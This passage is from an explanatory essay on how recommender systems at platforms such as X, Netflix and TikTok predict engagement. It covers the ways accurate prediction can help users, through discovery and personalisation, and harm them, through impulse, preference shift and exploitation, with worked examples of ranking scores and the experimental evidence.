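# Can recommender systems that predict what consumers want do harm as well as good?

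## What it means for a recommendation to help or harm

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond. The items may be products, films, songs, news stories, job adverts or posts from strangers. Recommender systems fill the opening screens of Amazon, Netflix, Spotify, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Unlike search engines, they do not need the person to ask for anything. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of news, since nobody can search for an event they have not yet heard of. Some recommenders use no information about the individual. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes a range from ranking by popularity to full personalisation, in which a model predicts each person's behaviour from their past behaviour.

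Suppose a young woman lingers on a few TikTok videos about losing weight, without liking or commenting on them, and over the following days more of them appear in her feed. *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern, drawing on interviews with 17 young people in Britain who had experience of disordered eating. One interviewee said of such a video that "you know you shouldn't, but you do", and that she then got "more and more and more". A run of increasingly similar recommendations that follows from a person's earlier interactions is commonly called a rabbit hole. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission used the phrase in a preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026. TikTok disputes the finding.

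The same sequence of events could help someone. A woman whose doctor has advised her to lose weight may linger on the videos because they are useful, and be glad of more. Even for people with eating disorders, the feed can do both good and harm. Researchers at Loughborough, Bristol and Melbourne interviewed 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes their accounts of repetitive weight-loss videos, but also of recovery advice and messages that one participant called "that little boost that everything's ok". A woman who is helped and one who is harmed may see identical videos for identical lengths of time, but they differ in what they wanted and in how the videos affected them.

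### What a pause reveals

Platforms mostly observe engagement, meaning behaviour they can record, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares and purchases. Engagement-based ranking orders items by the engagement a model predicts they will produce. To treat such a ranking as a service to the user, a designer must assume that what people choose shows what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference and use it widely.

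Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, tests that assumption on a viewer who skips one video and then stops on the next for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more. The second video may have been merely eye-catching, and the viewer may have no preference between the two, may think the second a waste of time and prefer the first, or may prefer something unlike either. The viewer may also have hate-watched it, or a spouse may have started talking and nobody was watching. A system that records only watch time would record the same twelve seconds in all six cases.

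A considered preference is what a person says they want on reflection, which can differ from what they click. Brown takes the underlying idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished a desire from the desire to have or be rid of that desire. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. Watching the smoker light up doesn't show whether that second desire exists, so the usual way to find out is to ask.

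Asking users directly also has faults. Stray and colleagues note that the wording of a question changes the answers, that respondents tend to give answers others would approve of, and that platforms can survey only a tiny fraction of their users. Behavioural records are larger by many orders of magnitude, which is one practical reason recommenders rely on them. But these records may not reflect value, and Stray and colleagues allow for this by defining engagement as behaviours that people *think* correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

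### How an accurate prediction can do harm

A recommender that guesses wrongly wastes a little of a person's time. The harms that matter here can occur when it guesses right.

A recommendation may satisfy an impulse that the person does not endorse. Someone who meant to be asleep by eleven watches celebrity clips until one in the morning because the system has correctly predicted that each clip will hold their attention. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, while the guest who emptied it hopes that the bowl will go elsewhere. The paper describes the guest as having an impulsive self that reaches for the next chip and a reflective self that meant to stop after a certain number, and it treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. The platform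 in the paper's mathematical model aims only to serve its users' welfare, but it can still make them worse off because it infers what they want from what they do. Appealing to impulse is not always harmful in this model, and a host who refills the salad bowl may be doing exactly what the guest would want.

A recommender may also change what a person wants. A runner who came for training advice sees months of videos about lean physiques and ends up caring more about being thin than about being fast. Such a change, caused by what the person saw, is called a preference shift, and the usual measures of success miss it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well, so long as the user stayed engaged. Their demonstrations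 are simulations, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. Many shifts are welcome. Brown tells of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify had repeatedly suggested series and playlists on lesbian and bisexual themes. It is hard to say whether the recommendations changed her or helped her notice something already there, and research on preference shift generally faces the same difficulty.

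Exploitation means using a predictable weakness of a person to get a choice that serves someone else and leaves that person worse off. A lender who infers from browsing data that someone is desperate for money, and advertises a high-interest loan to them at that moment, is exploiting them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses a similar example and defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons that the other person can examine. Whether manipulation must be covert is open to dispute. Guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Exploitation, as used here, can be open or hidden.

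A platform that knows consumers' weaknesses does not always harm them. In an economic model by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), a platform learns which products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are. The platform's better information benefits consumers if the gloss wears off quickly, but leaves them worse off if it lasts, because the platform can profit from their mistake for longer.

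One feed can do several of these things to the same viewer. The woman who lingered on weight-loss videos may be watching what she would rather skip, and may slowly come to want a lower weight than she did before. Advertisers may also target her. Some people in the Loughborough interviews felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness adverts after engaging with material about eating disorders.

Recommendations can also harm people who don't use the system. A travel feed that sends crowds to a little-known village may please the visitors but make life worse for residents who have never opened the app. Hostile political posts may likewise harm the group they attack, even if their readers enjoy them.

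### Standards for judging harm

Calling any of this harm requires a standard, and researchers use several. One is the person's own considered view, which a survey can approximate by asking whether they want to see more of an item. Another is wellbeing, which psychologists measure by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", or by counting symptoms of anxiety, depression or disordered eating.

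Autonomy, the capacity to make decisions for reasons one recognises as one's own, is a separate standard. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms autonomy even when the victim loses no money, and they consider this the deeper harm. This harm is also the hardest to quantify. Effects on people other than the user are a further standard, which surveys of users cannot fully capture.

The same recommendation can be helpful by one of these standards and harmful by another. Stray and colleagues describe a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder. Suppose research shows that dieting videos are bad for such people, but this user has said she wants to see them. May the platform refuse to show them, or must it? Showing the videos harms her by the standard of wellbeing, but if her request reflects her considered view, it helps her by that standard. Respect for her autonomy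 is a reason not to remove the videos quietly, since that would steer her without her knowledge, but the platform could still tell her about the risk and let her decide. If she tends to forward what she watches to a younger sister, the effect on others is a further reason to withhold the videos.

Data can be used to measure what the videos do to her, but not to decide which standard should prevail. Preference shift makes that choice harder. If months of recommendations have changed what she wants on reflection, her considered views before and after may conflict, and a survey at the end records only the later one.

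### What a fair comparison requires

Interviews and usage records do not establish whether the feed caused the harm. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without. Those with eating disorders were slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos and much more likely to receive them, according to the later review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), *TikTok and Eating Disorders*. This is good evidence of what the system delivers to whom but weak evidence of the videos' effects, because the two groups already differed before anyone opened the app, and the recommender responds to such differences. Recommendations also shape behaviour, which trains the next recommendations. Through this feedback loop, illness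 and exposure can each increase the other. The Loughborough interviews have a similar limit, and Loughborough University's *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content* describes them as self-reported experiences, not causal findings.

In a randomised experiment, researchers break the loop at one point by using a lottery to assign people to different feeds. The groups then resemble each other on average in illness, age, politics and everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed is the cause.

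The result depends on what the other group received. Asking people to leave a platform measures the effect of the whole platform, including friends, messages and the time it takes up. Stray and colleagues cite a study in which people who deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks reported better wellbeing, but researchers cannot tell from such a study how much of the change came from the ranking. To isolate the ranking, researchers keep people on the platform and change the order of what they see.

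Researchers often compare a recommender with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This comparison holds constant whom a person follows, so it separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the person's choice of accounts. But a chronological feed isn't neutral, because it favours whoever posts most often, and it suits apps like TikTok poorly because following matters less there. A popularity-based feed gives everyone the same list, so comparing a recommender with it tests what personalisation adds. Carroll and colleagues ask how wants would have drifted without a recommender, using a random feed as a rough stand-in for that case. Whether a system looks harmful can therefore depend on the baseline.

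*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological baseline. For 806 users of Twitter (now X), the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from followed accounts. Each user then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. If the ranked tweets are angrier, the users' choice of accounts cannot be the whole explanation. Users might still prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow, so the researchers also asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The study audited the two feeds but did not assign people to use one of them for weeks, so it cannot show lasting effects.

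Studies measure their outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average, and the standardised effect is

effect = (average with the tested feed − average with the comparison feed) ÷ standard deviation

Milli and colleagues compared tweets selected by an engagement-based ranking with those in the chronological timeline, measuring differences in standard deviations of the chronological timeline. The tweets selected by engagement were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan. Immediately after reading one of these tweets, readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.08 better about their own side.

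An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small for any one person. On a 100-point wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 20, it is 2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size moves the average person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 54th percentile. A randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group will then outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53 times in 100.

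Over a large population, the same effect can matter a good deal. Suppose 5% of people have symptoms above a threshold for clinical concern, and a feed raises everyone's symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations. The share above the threshold rises to about 6.1%, or some 11,000 more people in every million. An average can also hide differences between users. The average effect is 0.1 if everyone shifts by that amount, but also if a tenth of users shift by a full standard deviation and the rest do not change.

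Detecting small effects requires large experiments. A simple two-group trial needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. A trial with 50 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 or more, so a null result is almost no evidence about whether there is an effect of 0.1. With 10,000 in each group, the margin of error shrinks to about ±0.03, so a result near zero is evidence that the average effect is smaller than 0.1.

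## How a recommender predicts what a person will choose

An experiment that swaps one feed for another usually changes only one stage of a longer process. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes this process on a large platform. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation narrows the rest, which can be billions of items, to a pool small enough to score. Ranking scores each item for one particular person, and re-ranking then adjusts the order, for example so that one author does not fill the screen. The platform records what the person does with the feed and uses that data to train the next round of predictions.

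X offers the most detailed public view of such a system. It published much of its ranking code in March 2023, again in 2025 and repeatedly in 2026. The August 2026 release included the numbers that set how much each kind of response counts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) points out that outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

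### Signals and candidates

Besides engagement, Moehring and colleagues list other signals that platforms collect, including survey answers, muted words, age, location, time of day and visits to other websites that carry the platform's tracking code. Someone who mutes a topic has stated a preference. Many kinds of engagement, like watch time, are more ambiguous. A comment may come from a reader who hated the post, a person may follow an account to keep track of an opponent, and a purchase may be an impulse.

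A model that examines items closely is too slow to run on billions of them, so a faster method first picks the candidates. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes X's 2023 system, which gathered about 1,500 posts for each feed request. Roughly half came from accounts the person followed, and a simple statistical model narrowed the pool before the main model ran. The 2025 code gathered about 1,700 posts. It drew posts from accounts the person didn't follow using about 35 sources, and one of its tools sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities with shared interests.

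*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, describes how each request narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50, of which 35 are displayed. The 15 spare posts fill the gaps when late safety checks remove something. A post that never becomes a candidate cannot appear, however much the person would have liked it.

### Matrix factorisation

Imagine a table with a row for every viewer and a column for every film, with a number in each cell where a viewer has watched or rated that film. Almost all the cells are empty, and to recommend a film is to estimate an empty cell. Matrix factorisation gives each viewer and each film a short list of numbers, known as a vector. It chooses these numbers so that combining a viewer's vector with a film's vector comes close to the cells already filled in. With two numbers each, the combination is

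score = (viewer's first number × film's first number) + (viewer's second number × film's second number)

Take a viewer with the vector (0.9, 0.2). Film A has the vector (1.0, 0.1) and film B has (0.2, 0.9).

- Film A: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92
- Film B: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.36

The system recommends A. An analyst who looked through the films might find that the first number corresponds to suspense and the second to comedy, but nobody supplies those labels, and often the numbers don't match any label.

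The numbers begin as random values, and training corrects them a little at a time. Suppose the viewer abandons film A after five minutes, and the platform records a 0 where the system had predicted 0.92. The error is −0.92. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving the film's vector alone for simplicity, the correction is

new viewer vector = (0.9, 0.2) + 0.1 × (−0.92) × (1.0, 0.1) ≈ (0.81, 0.19)

The score for A falls to 0.83, and the score for B falls from 0.36 to 0.33, even though the viewer has done nothing with B. In full training the films' vectors change too, so one person's viewing slightly changes the predictions for other viewers. The procedure repeats such steps until the sum of the squared errors over all the filled cells stops shrinking.

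The method has too few numbers to memorise each person separately, so it has to fill empty cells using patterns that many people share. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) covers two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles, which would make a table of 14 billion cells. If every user and title had a vector of 50 numbers, the system would hold about 100 million numbers, less than 1% of the number of cells.

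Basic matrix factorisation cannot learn about a film that nobody has watched. Zielnicki and colleagues extend their model to handle such films by using each film's characteristics and the labels people have given it. Basic matrix factorisation also ignores the order in which people watch films, so a person who watched thrillers last year and comedies this week gets the same vector as one who did the reverse.

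### Sequence models

A sequence model takes the titles a person has watched, in order, and condenses them into a vector that represents the person's current preferences. Zielnicki and colleagues use a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind large language models such as ChatGPT. The transformer's central operation, attention, gives each title in the history a weight that depends on the context and then takes a weighted average.

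Suppose a viewer watched two thrillers, with vectors (1.0, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2), and last night a comedy, with vector (0.2, 0.9). An equal average of the three is (0.7, 0.4), which gives film A a score of 0.74 and film B a score of 0.50. If the model has learned that last night's choice best predicts tonight's, it might use weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The current state is then (0.5, 0.6), and film B, the comedy, ranks first with 0.64 to film A's 0.56. A real model learns its weights from millions of histories, and the latest item need not get the largest weight. For example, a film from three months ago may matter more if its sequel has just come out.

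This design also doesn't need to store a separate vector for each viewer. Two people with identical histories get identical states, and the model grows with the number of titles, not the number of users. Netflix relied on matrix factorisation about ten years before the study, and Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that going back to it would reduce viewing by 4%. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's 2026 ranker combines the two ideas by using a lasting representation of each user together with the user's recent interactions.

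### A forecast for each response

Social media platforms usually predict several ways a person might respond to the same post. The main model in X's 2025 code estimated the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement. By August 2026 X was making about 60 predictions, including how many seconds a person would look at a post and the chance that they would mute, block or report its author.

Engineers train such a model on records of posts the platform showed people and how they responded. For each record, the model estimates the probability p of a particular response, such as a like. A common training rule assigns a penalty of −ln(p) if the person liked the post and −ln(1 − p) if they did not. A forecast of 0.10 therefore receives a penalty of 2.30 if the person liked the post and 0.11 if they did not. Over many posts, this rule favors forecasts that match actual outcomes, so about one in ten posts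 with a forecast of 0.10 should receive a like.

To rank posts, a platform must also decide how much each predicted reaction is worth. Li and Gao distinguish this judgement from the forecasting task of estimating how a person will react.

### Combining the forecasts into one score

The usual way to express that judgement is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

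Suppose a like counts for 1 point, a reply for 10 and a share for 5. Post A is a photograph of a friend's garden. Post B blames cyclists for everything wrong with the city.

| | Like | Reply | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 + 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.59 |

Post B ranks higher, although the person is less than half as likely to like it. This can happen even if every forecast in the table is correct, because the order depends on the weight given to replies. B comes first whenever a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes.

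X's actual weights have been more lopsided than these. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. According to an analysis of that release cited by Bekavac and Mayer, a reply counted 150 times as much as a like if the post's author engaged with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that predicted negative feedback also had a high weight, and that platforms change such weights often. X has kept changing its weights. The newest figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, so they rest on one person's reading of the code.

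| Release of X's code | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | high negative weight | Li and Gao; Knight First Amendment Institute |
| 2025 | withheld | withheld | withheld | Bekavac and Mayer |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5, or 20 on original posts between people who follow each other | −43.2 | *A Like Is Worth 0.5*; Mick |
| After 24 November 2026 | 0.708 | 20 between people who follow each other | −55.72 | Mick |

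These weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. The August code gave a predicted report a weight of −234 and a predicted like a weight of 0.5, which led some to claim, mistakenly, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare. If a viewer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting a post, the report term subtracts only about 0.002 from the score, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all, an explanation that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds in the code's comments.

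A predicted negative reaction can still change which post ranks higher. In the latest figures, a predicted "not interested" counts against a post as much as 78.7 likes count for it. In the example of the garden and cyclist posts, where a like counts 1, post B would rank below post A if the viewer's chance of marking it "not interested" were more than about 0.43 percentage points higher than for post A. The model learns from people who used the button, so whether the score protects people from posts they dislike depends on how many of them use it.

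Further rules adjust the score after the sum. In the August code, posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score. If post B came from such an account, its score would drop from 0.59 to 0.44, which is still higher than the garden post's. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Another step penalises posts that resemble each other too closely.

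### Facebook's change in 2018

Facebook made the best-known change of this kind in January 2018, when it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly among friends and family. The Wall Street Journal reported how the company scored these interactions, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. A like earned one point; a share without added text, or a reaction such as a heart or an angry face, earned five; and a substantial comment earned 30.

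If every reply in the earlier example were a substantial comment, this scale would give the garden photograph 0.45 and the attack on cyclists 1.59, raising the ratio between them from about 2.4 to 3.5. An angry face counted as much as a heart, so the points measured how strongly people responded, not whether they were pleased.

A high weight on comments may not always reward provocation, and Li and Gao argue almost the opposite. They treat replies and quotations as thoughtful responses, because these take effort, and likes and reposts as instant reactions. In their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, they compared posts with the same total engagement. For posts linking to low-credibility websites, 33% of all replies, reposts and quotations were replies, compared with 46% for posts linking to high-credibility ones. On this evidence, a low reply weight could favour unreliable sources.

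Writing a long comment takes effort but not necessarily reflection. Moehring and colleagues observe that someone may write one while ranting on impulse. A reply to a careful news report enters the sum in the same way as a reply to post B, unless the platform separately measures what replies contain.

Changing the weights may also alter a feed less than the two-post example suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 system in a simulation and applied the weights of August 2026, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. The new order of posts correlated with the old one at 0.995, where 1 would mean an identical order. One likely reason is that posts that attract many replies also tend to attract likes and reposts, so few pairs are as finely balanced as the garden and cyclist posts. The comparison held people's behaviour and the supply of posts fixed, so it could not show how authors would write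 differently once they learned which posts the feed ranks higher.

Li and Gao are more concerned with the sum itself because, whatever the weights, it lets a lot of one response make up for a lack of another. A post can reach the top on instant reactions alone, even if it is very unlikely to get a considered reply.

### How far language models do the ranking

Since January 2026 X has ranked its main feed with a transformer that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, adapted from its language model Grok-1. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes the adaptation, and a later version, xAI's *x algorithm*, keeps the design. The model predicts the probabilities of likes, replies and other responses, and does not write text or explain its choices. X combines these probabilities in a weighted sum much like the one from 2023, so it still ranks posts by predicted engagement.

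Language models also label posts before the ranking. If X turns on this part of its 2025 code, Grok attaches 13 annotations to every post, and four filters can remove posts it marks as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine how Grok assigns these labels, because the release contained neither its instructions nor definitions of labels such as "slop" and "low quality". The annotations are off by default in the published code, which does not show which settings X uses.

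Labels of this kind could lower the ranking of posts like the one about cyclists. According to Mick, Grok now marks posts written to attract replies, and according to X's documentation, predicted replies do not count towards a marked post's ranking. Post B's score would then fall from 0.59 to 0.09, well below that of the garden photograph. Mick only infers that the rule is active, having not found the final switch for it in the public code.

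Meta is moving the same way. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its adverts. His statement leaves open how much language models contribute to ranking at Meta today.

The move to large trained models makes favouritism harder to find. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, and anyone could read those numbers. By 2025 the multipliers had been removed or no longer ran, but the ranking model still used the author's subscription status as one input among many. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether it raised or lowered a post's score. Wiedemann, in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, similarly argues that the release of X's Grok-based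 ranker is less transparent than it may look, because earlier code showed certain political preferences openly.

### Display and retraining

A recommender's scores affect people only through what appears on the screen. Zielnicki and colleagues report that the vast majority of Netflix viewing that comes from recommendations starts in the first ten titles of the first ten rows of the home page. Those 100 places are filled from a catalogue of about 7,000 titles. On X, the advertising system can reorder posts after they are ranked, so that adverts appear only next to suitable material.

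The feedback loop limits what the platform learns. If the viewer argues with post B, the next version of the model will predict more replies to similar posts, and the feed will include more of those posts. The platform then collects plenty of data on how the viewer responds to provocation and very little on how they respond to posts about gardens. Repeated rounds may also change the viewer's tastes, but the data would become lopsided even if they didn't.

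What a recommender displays also affects what people choose. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to an average Netflix user triples the chance that the user watches it. A system that treats every viewing as a sign of taste would attribute some of the recommendation's effect to the user's taste. To separate the two, their model gives recommended titles a bonus and estimates its size from differences in what Netflix showed to otherwise similar people.

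### Exploration

A recommender that always shows the item with the highest estimate can fail to correct its early mistakes. Suppose the platform has shown post P 1,000 times and received 50 likes, a rate of 5%. Post Q is new, and none of the first ten people to see it liked it. Q's true rate could still be 10%, since a post with that rate would get no likes in ten showings about a third of the time. If the system stops showing Q because its record is worse, it will get no more data to correct its estimate.

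Exploration means showing uncertain items to learn about them. One method draws a random like rate for each post from the range of rates that fit its record, and shows the post with the highest draw. It tries new posts often, but rarely shows them once there is strong evidence that few people like them. If every rate was equally likely at the start, Q's draw after ten failures will exceed 5% about 57 times in 100, so the method will keep showing Q. After 100 failures, Q's draw will exceed 5% only about once in 180 draws.

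The August 2026 code included an optional method of this type, which was off by default, and a simpler rule, which was on. The rule could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. Mick says X has since extended the rule to authors with up to 50,000 followers and limited each trial to people who read the post's language.

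Exploration shows some people posts they like less so that the system can serve others better. It also provides the random variation that ordinary logs lack. Zielnicki and colleagues used an experiment at Netflix that randomly gave some kinds of titles more prominence and others less. They compared what people switched to with what their model had predicted, and the two correlated at 0.86. The model could therefore predict fairly well how people would respond to screens somewhat different from the ones Netflix had chosen for them.

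### What the system never observes

All of this training depends on events that a platform can log, and a platform can't log satisfaction directly. The closest substitute is a survey. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey question, and Moehring and colleagues describe systems that learn from such responses to predict how other people would answer "Is this item worth your time?" For most people, the platform therefore still has only an estimate of satisfaction.

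People usually regret their viewing too late for the platform to record it. Someone who watches celebrity clips for two hours, until one in the morning, may not feel annoyed until the next day, when the app is closed. If they open it again at lunch, the platform records a returning user. The "not interested" button would not capture the regret either, since they may have enjoyed every clip and regret only the time they spent.

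The system also records choices only among the items it shows. From a person's responses to 35 displayed posts, it can learn which of them she preferred, but it learns nothing directly about the thousands of candidates left out, or about whether she would rather have seen a different set altogether. Suppose one of those candidates was an essay she would have saved and discussed with friends for weeks, but the model scored it 0.05 and ranked it nine-hundredth. She never sees the essay, so the next round of training contains no response from her that could correct the score.

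## What accurate prediction gives consumers

If the model had scored that essay correctly, she would have read something she valued but would never have searched for. Cases like hers are the strongest argument for personalised recommendation. Catalogues are too large to look through, searching takes time, and many goods suit only a few people, who may not know about them.

Alibaba's marketplace had two billion listings when Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied it in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*. A shopper who looked at one listing a second would need 63 years to see them all. People stop searching much sooner, which costs them money. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) cites a study in which shoppers in a physical store saved $2.10 for each extra minute they spent searching.

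A bestseller list also shortens the search, and it needs no personal data. The case for personalisation therefore depends on what such a list leaves out. Wan and colleagues define what a product is worth to a shopper as

net value = quality + fit with the shopper's taste − price

Quality here means whatever all shoppers value alike, such as good stitching, and a public ranking can convey it. Fit differs from person to person, so a well-made, cheap jacket may still be the wrong cut for most of the people who see it. Personal data helps predict fit, so personalisation should add most where tastes differ most.

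Predicting each person's tastes should also help where supply is limited. If every traveller sees the same ranking of holiday flats, they all compete for the few at the top, even if the ranking is accurate. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), a mathematical analysis, concludes that when supply is limited, people's welfare depends on how much their tastes differ.

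People find out how much they like a film, book or podcast only by trying it. A recommendation can make someone aware of a film and also tell her that she would probably enjoy it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) separated these two effects in an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Users reported what they expected of certain films but received recommendations for only some of them, so the others got attention without an endorsement. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, the experiment showed that the information in a recommendation matters, as well as the exposure.

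### What Netflix users would watch under other rankings

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate how much viewing Netflix would lose if it ranked titles in a simpler way. Their model treats each day as a choice in which a user watches one title or nothing. A title's score combines the user's taste for it with the bonus for recommended titles, which depends on whether the title fills the banner at the top of the screen, one of the 25 most prominent places or one of the top 100. The chance of a viewing is

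chance of watching title A = e^(score of A) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^(score) over all titles)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing.

Suppose the catalogue holds only two films, and a user's scores are −2 for film A and −3 for film B. She has an 11.4% chance of watching A, a 4.2% chance of watching B and an 84.4% chance of watching neither. If Netflix recommends B, adding a bonus of 1.1 to its score, her chance of watching B rises to 11.6%. Her chance of watching A falls to 10.5%, and her chance of watching neither to 77.8%. About 88% of B's gain comes from evenings when she would have watched nothing, and the rest from evenings when she would have watched A.

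The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by two million American users in early 2025. A five-week randomised experiment confirmed the model's predictions of such shifts. Each of eight groups, with about a million users per group, saw more titles from one category, such as films or series in a particular language, and fewer from outside it.

After checking the model, they simulated three replacements for the current system. Engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 4% with matrix factorisation, by 12% if everyone saw the same popular titles, and by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random. The largest difference, 8 percentage points of current engagement, is between showing everyone the same list and using matrix factorisation, a fairly simple form of personalisation. Even with random recommendations, 84% of engagement would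 remain, since people can still search and can return to a series through the "continue watching" row, which the simulations did not change.

No Netflix user received these replacement feeds. The experiment altered screens about as much as the company's routine tests do, so it supports the model's predictions for modest changes better than for a complete replacement. The comparison also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and a well-tuned one might have lost less than 4%. On the other hand, the model assumes people would trust random suggestions as much as the current ones. Zielnicki and colleagues think people would trust them less, which would make the real losses larger.

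Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. They nevertheless decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users. Their model uses a single bonus to cover every way a recommendation can increase viewing. One user may watch a film because Netflix has introduced her to something she will love, and another because it was first on the screen. The bonus could be the same for both, even though they benefit differently. The authors argue that engagement is associated with keeping subscribers, and that people who stay probably benefit, but engagement can also rise while benefit falls.

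### Selection, exposure and targeting

Netflix users who are recommended a title are far more likely to watch it than average users who are not. Part of that gap would exist without the recommendation, because Netflix recommends crime dramas to people who already like them. Zielnicki and colleagues divide the gap into selection, exposure and targeting.

Suppose 0.10% of all users would watch a particular crime drama on a given day without a recommendation. The percentages below combine this invented figure with the study's average results.

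| Part of the gap | What it measures | Share of the gap | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | How much likelier the chosen users were to watch without any recommendation | 51.3% | 1.61% of them would watch, against 0.10% of all users: 1.51 points |
| Exposure | What the recommendation does to an average user | 6.8% | The chance triples from 0.10% to 0.30%: 0.20 points |
| Targeting | How much more the recommendation does to the chosen users than to an average user | 41.9% | It adds 1.43 points for them, against 0.20 for an average user: 1.23 points |

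In the example, 3.04% of the chosen users watch the drama. An analyst who compared them with everyone else would credit the recommendation with the whole 2.94-point gap, although it caused only 1.43 points. About 86% of that effect comes from targeting. Tripling an average user's chance of watching adds few viewers when the chance was tiny to begin with. Under matrix factorisation, the three parts of the gap would be roughly equal.

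The targeting figure depends on the assumption that a title gets the same bonus for every user, so it does not measure whether some people follow recommendations more readily than others. In the model, chosen users respond more strongly only because of their existing tastes and the other titles on offer.

These results also qualify the argument about niche goods, because targeting helps moderately popular titles most. Nearly everyone already finds the biggest hits, while the most obscure titles may appeal to too few people for the system to identify those people. Moderately popular titles have a sizeable but specific audience, many of whom might not have found them on their own.

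### When shoppers can search instead

On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, Alibaba randomly divided 555,800 people who opened its app into two groups. For one group, the home page algorithm used personal data as usual, including demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other, the same algorithm had only data about products and sellers, so it mostly recommended popular products. The home page recommendations contained no sponsored listings.

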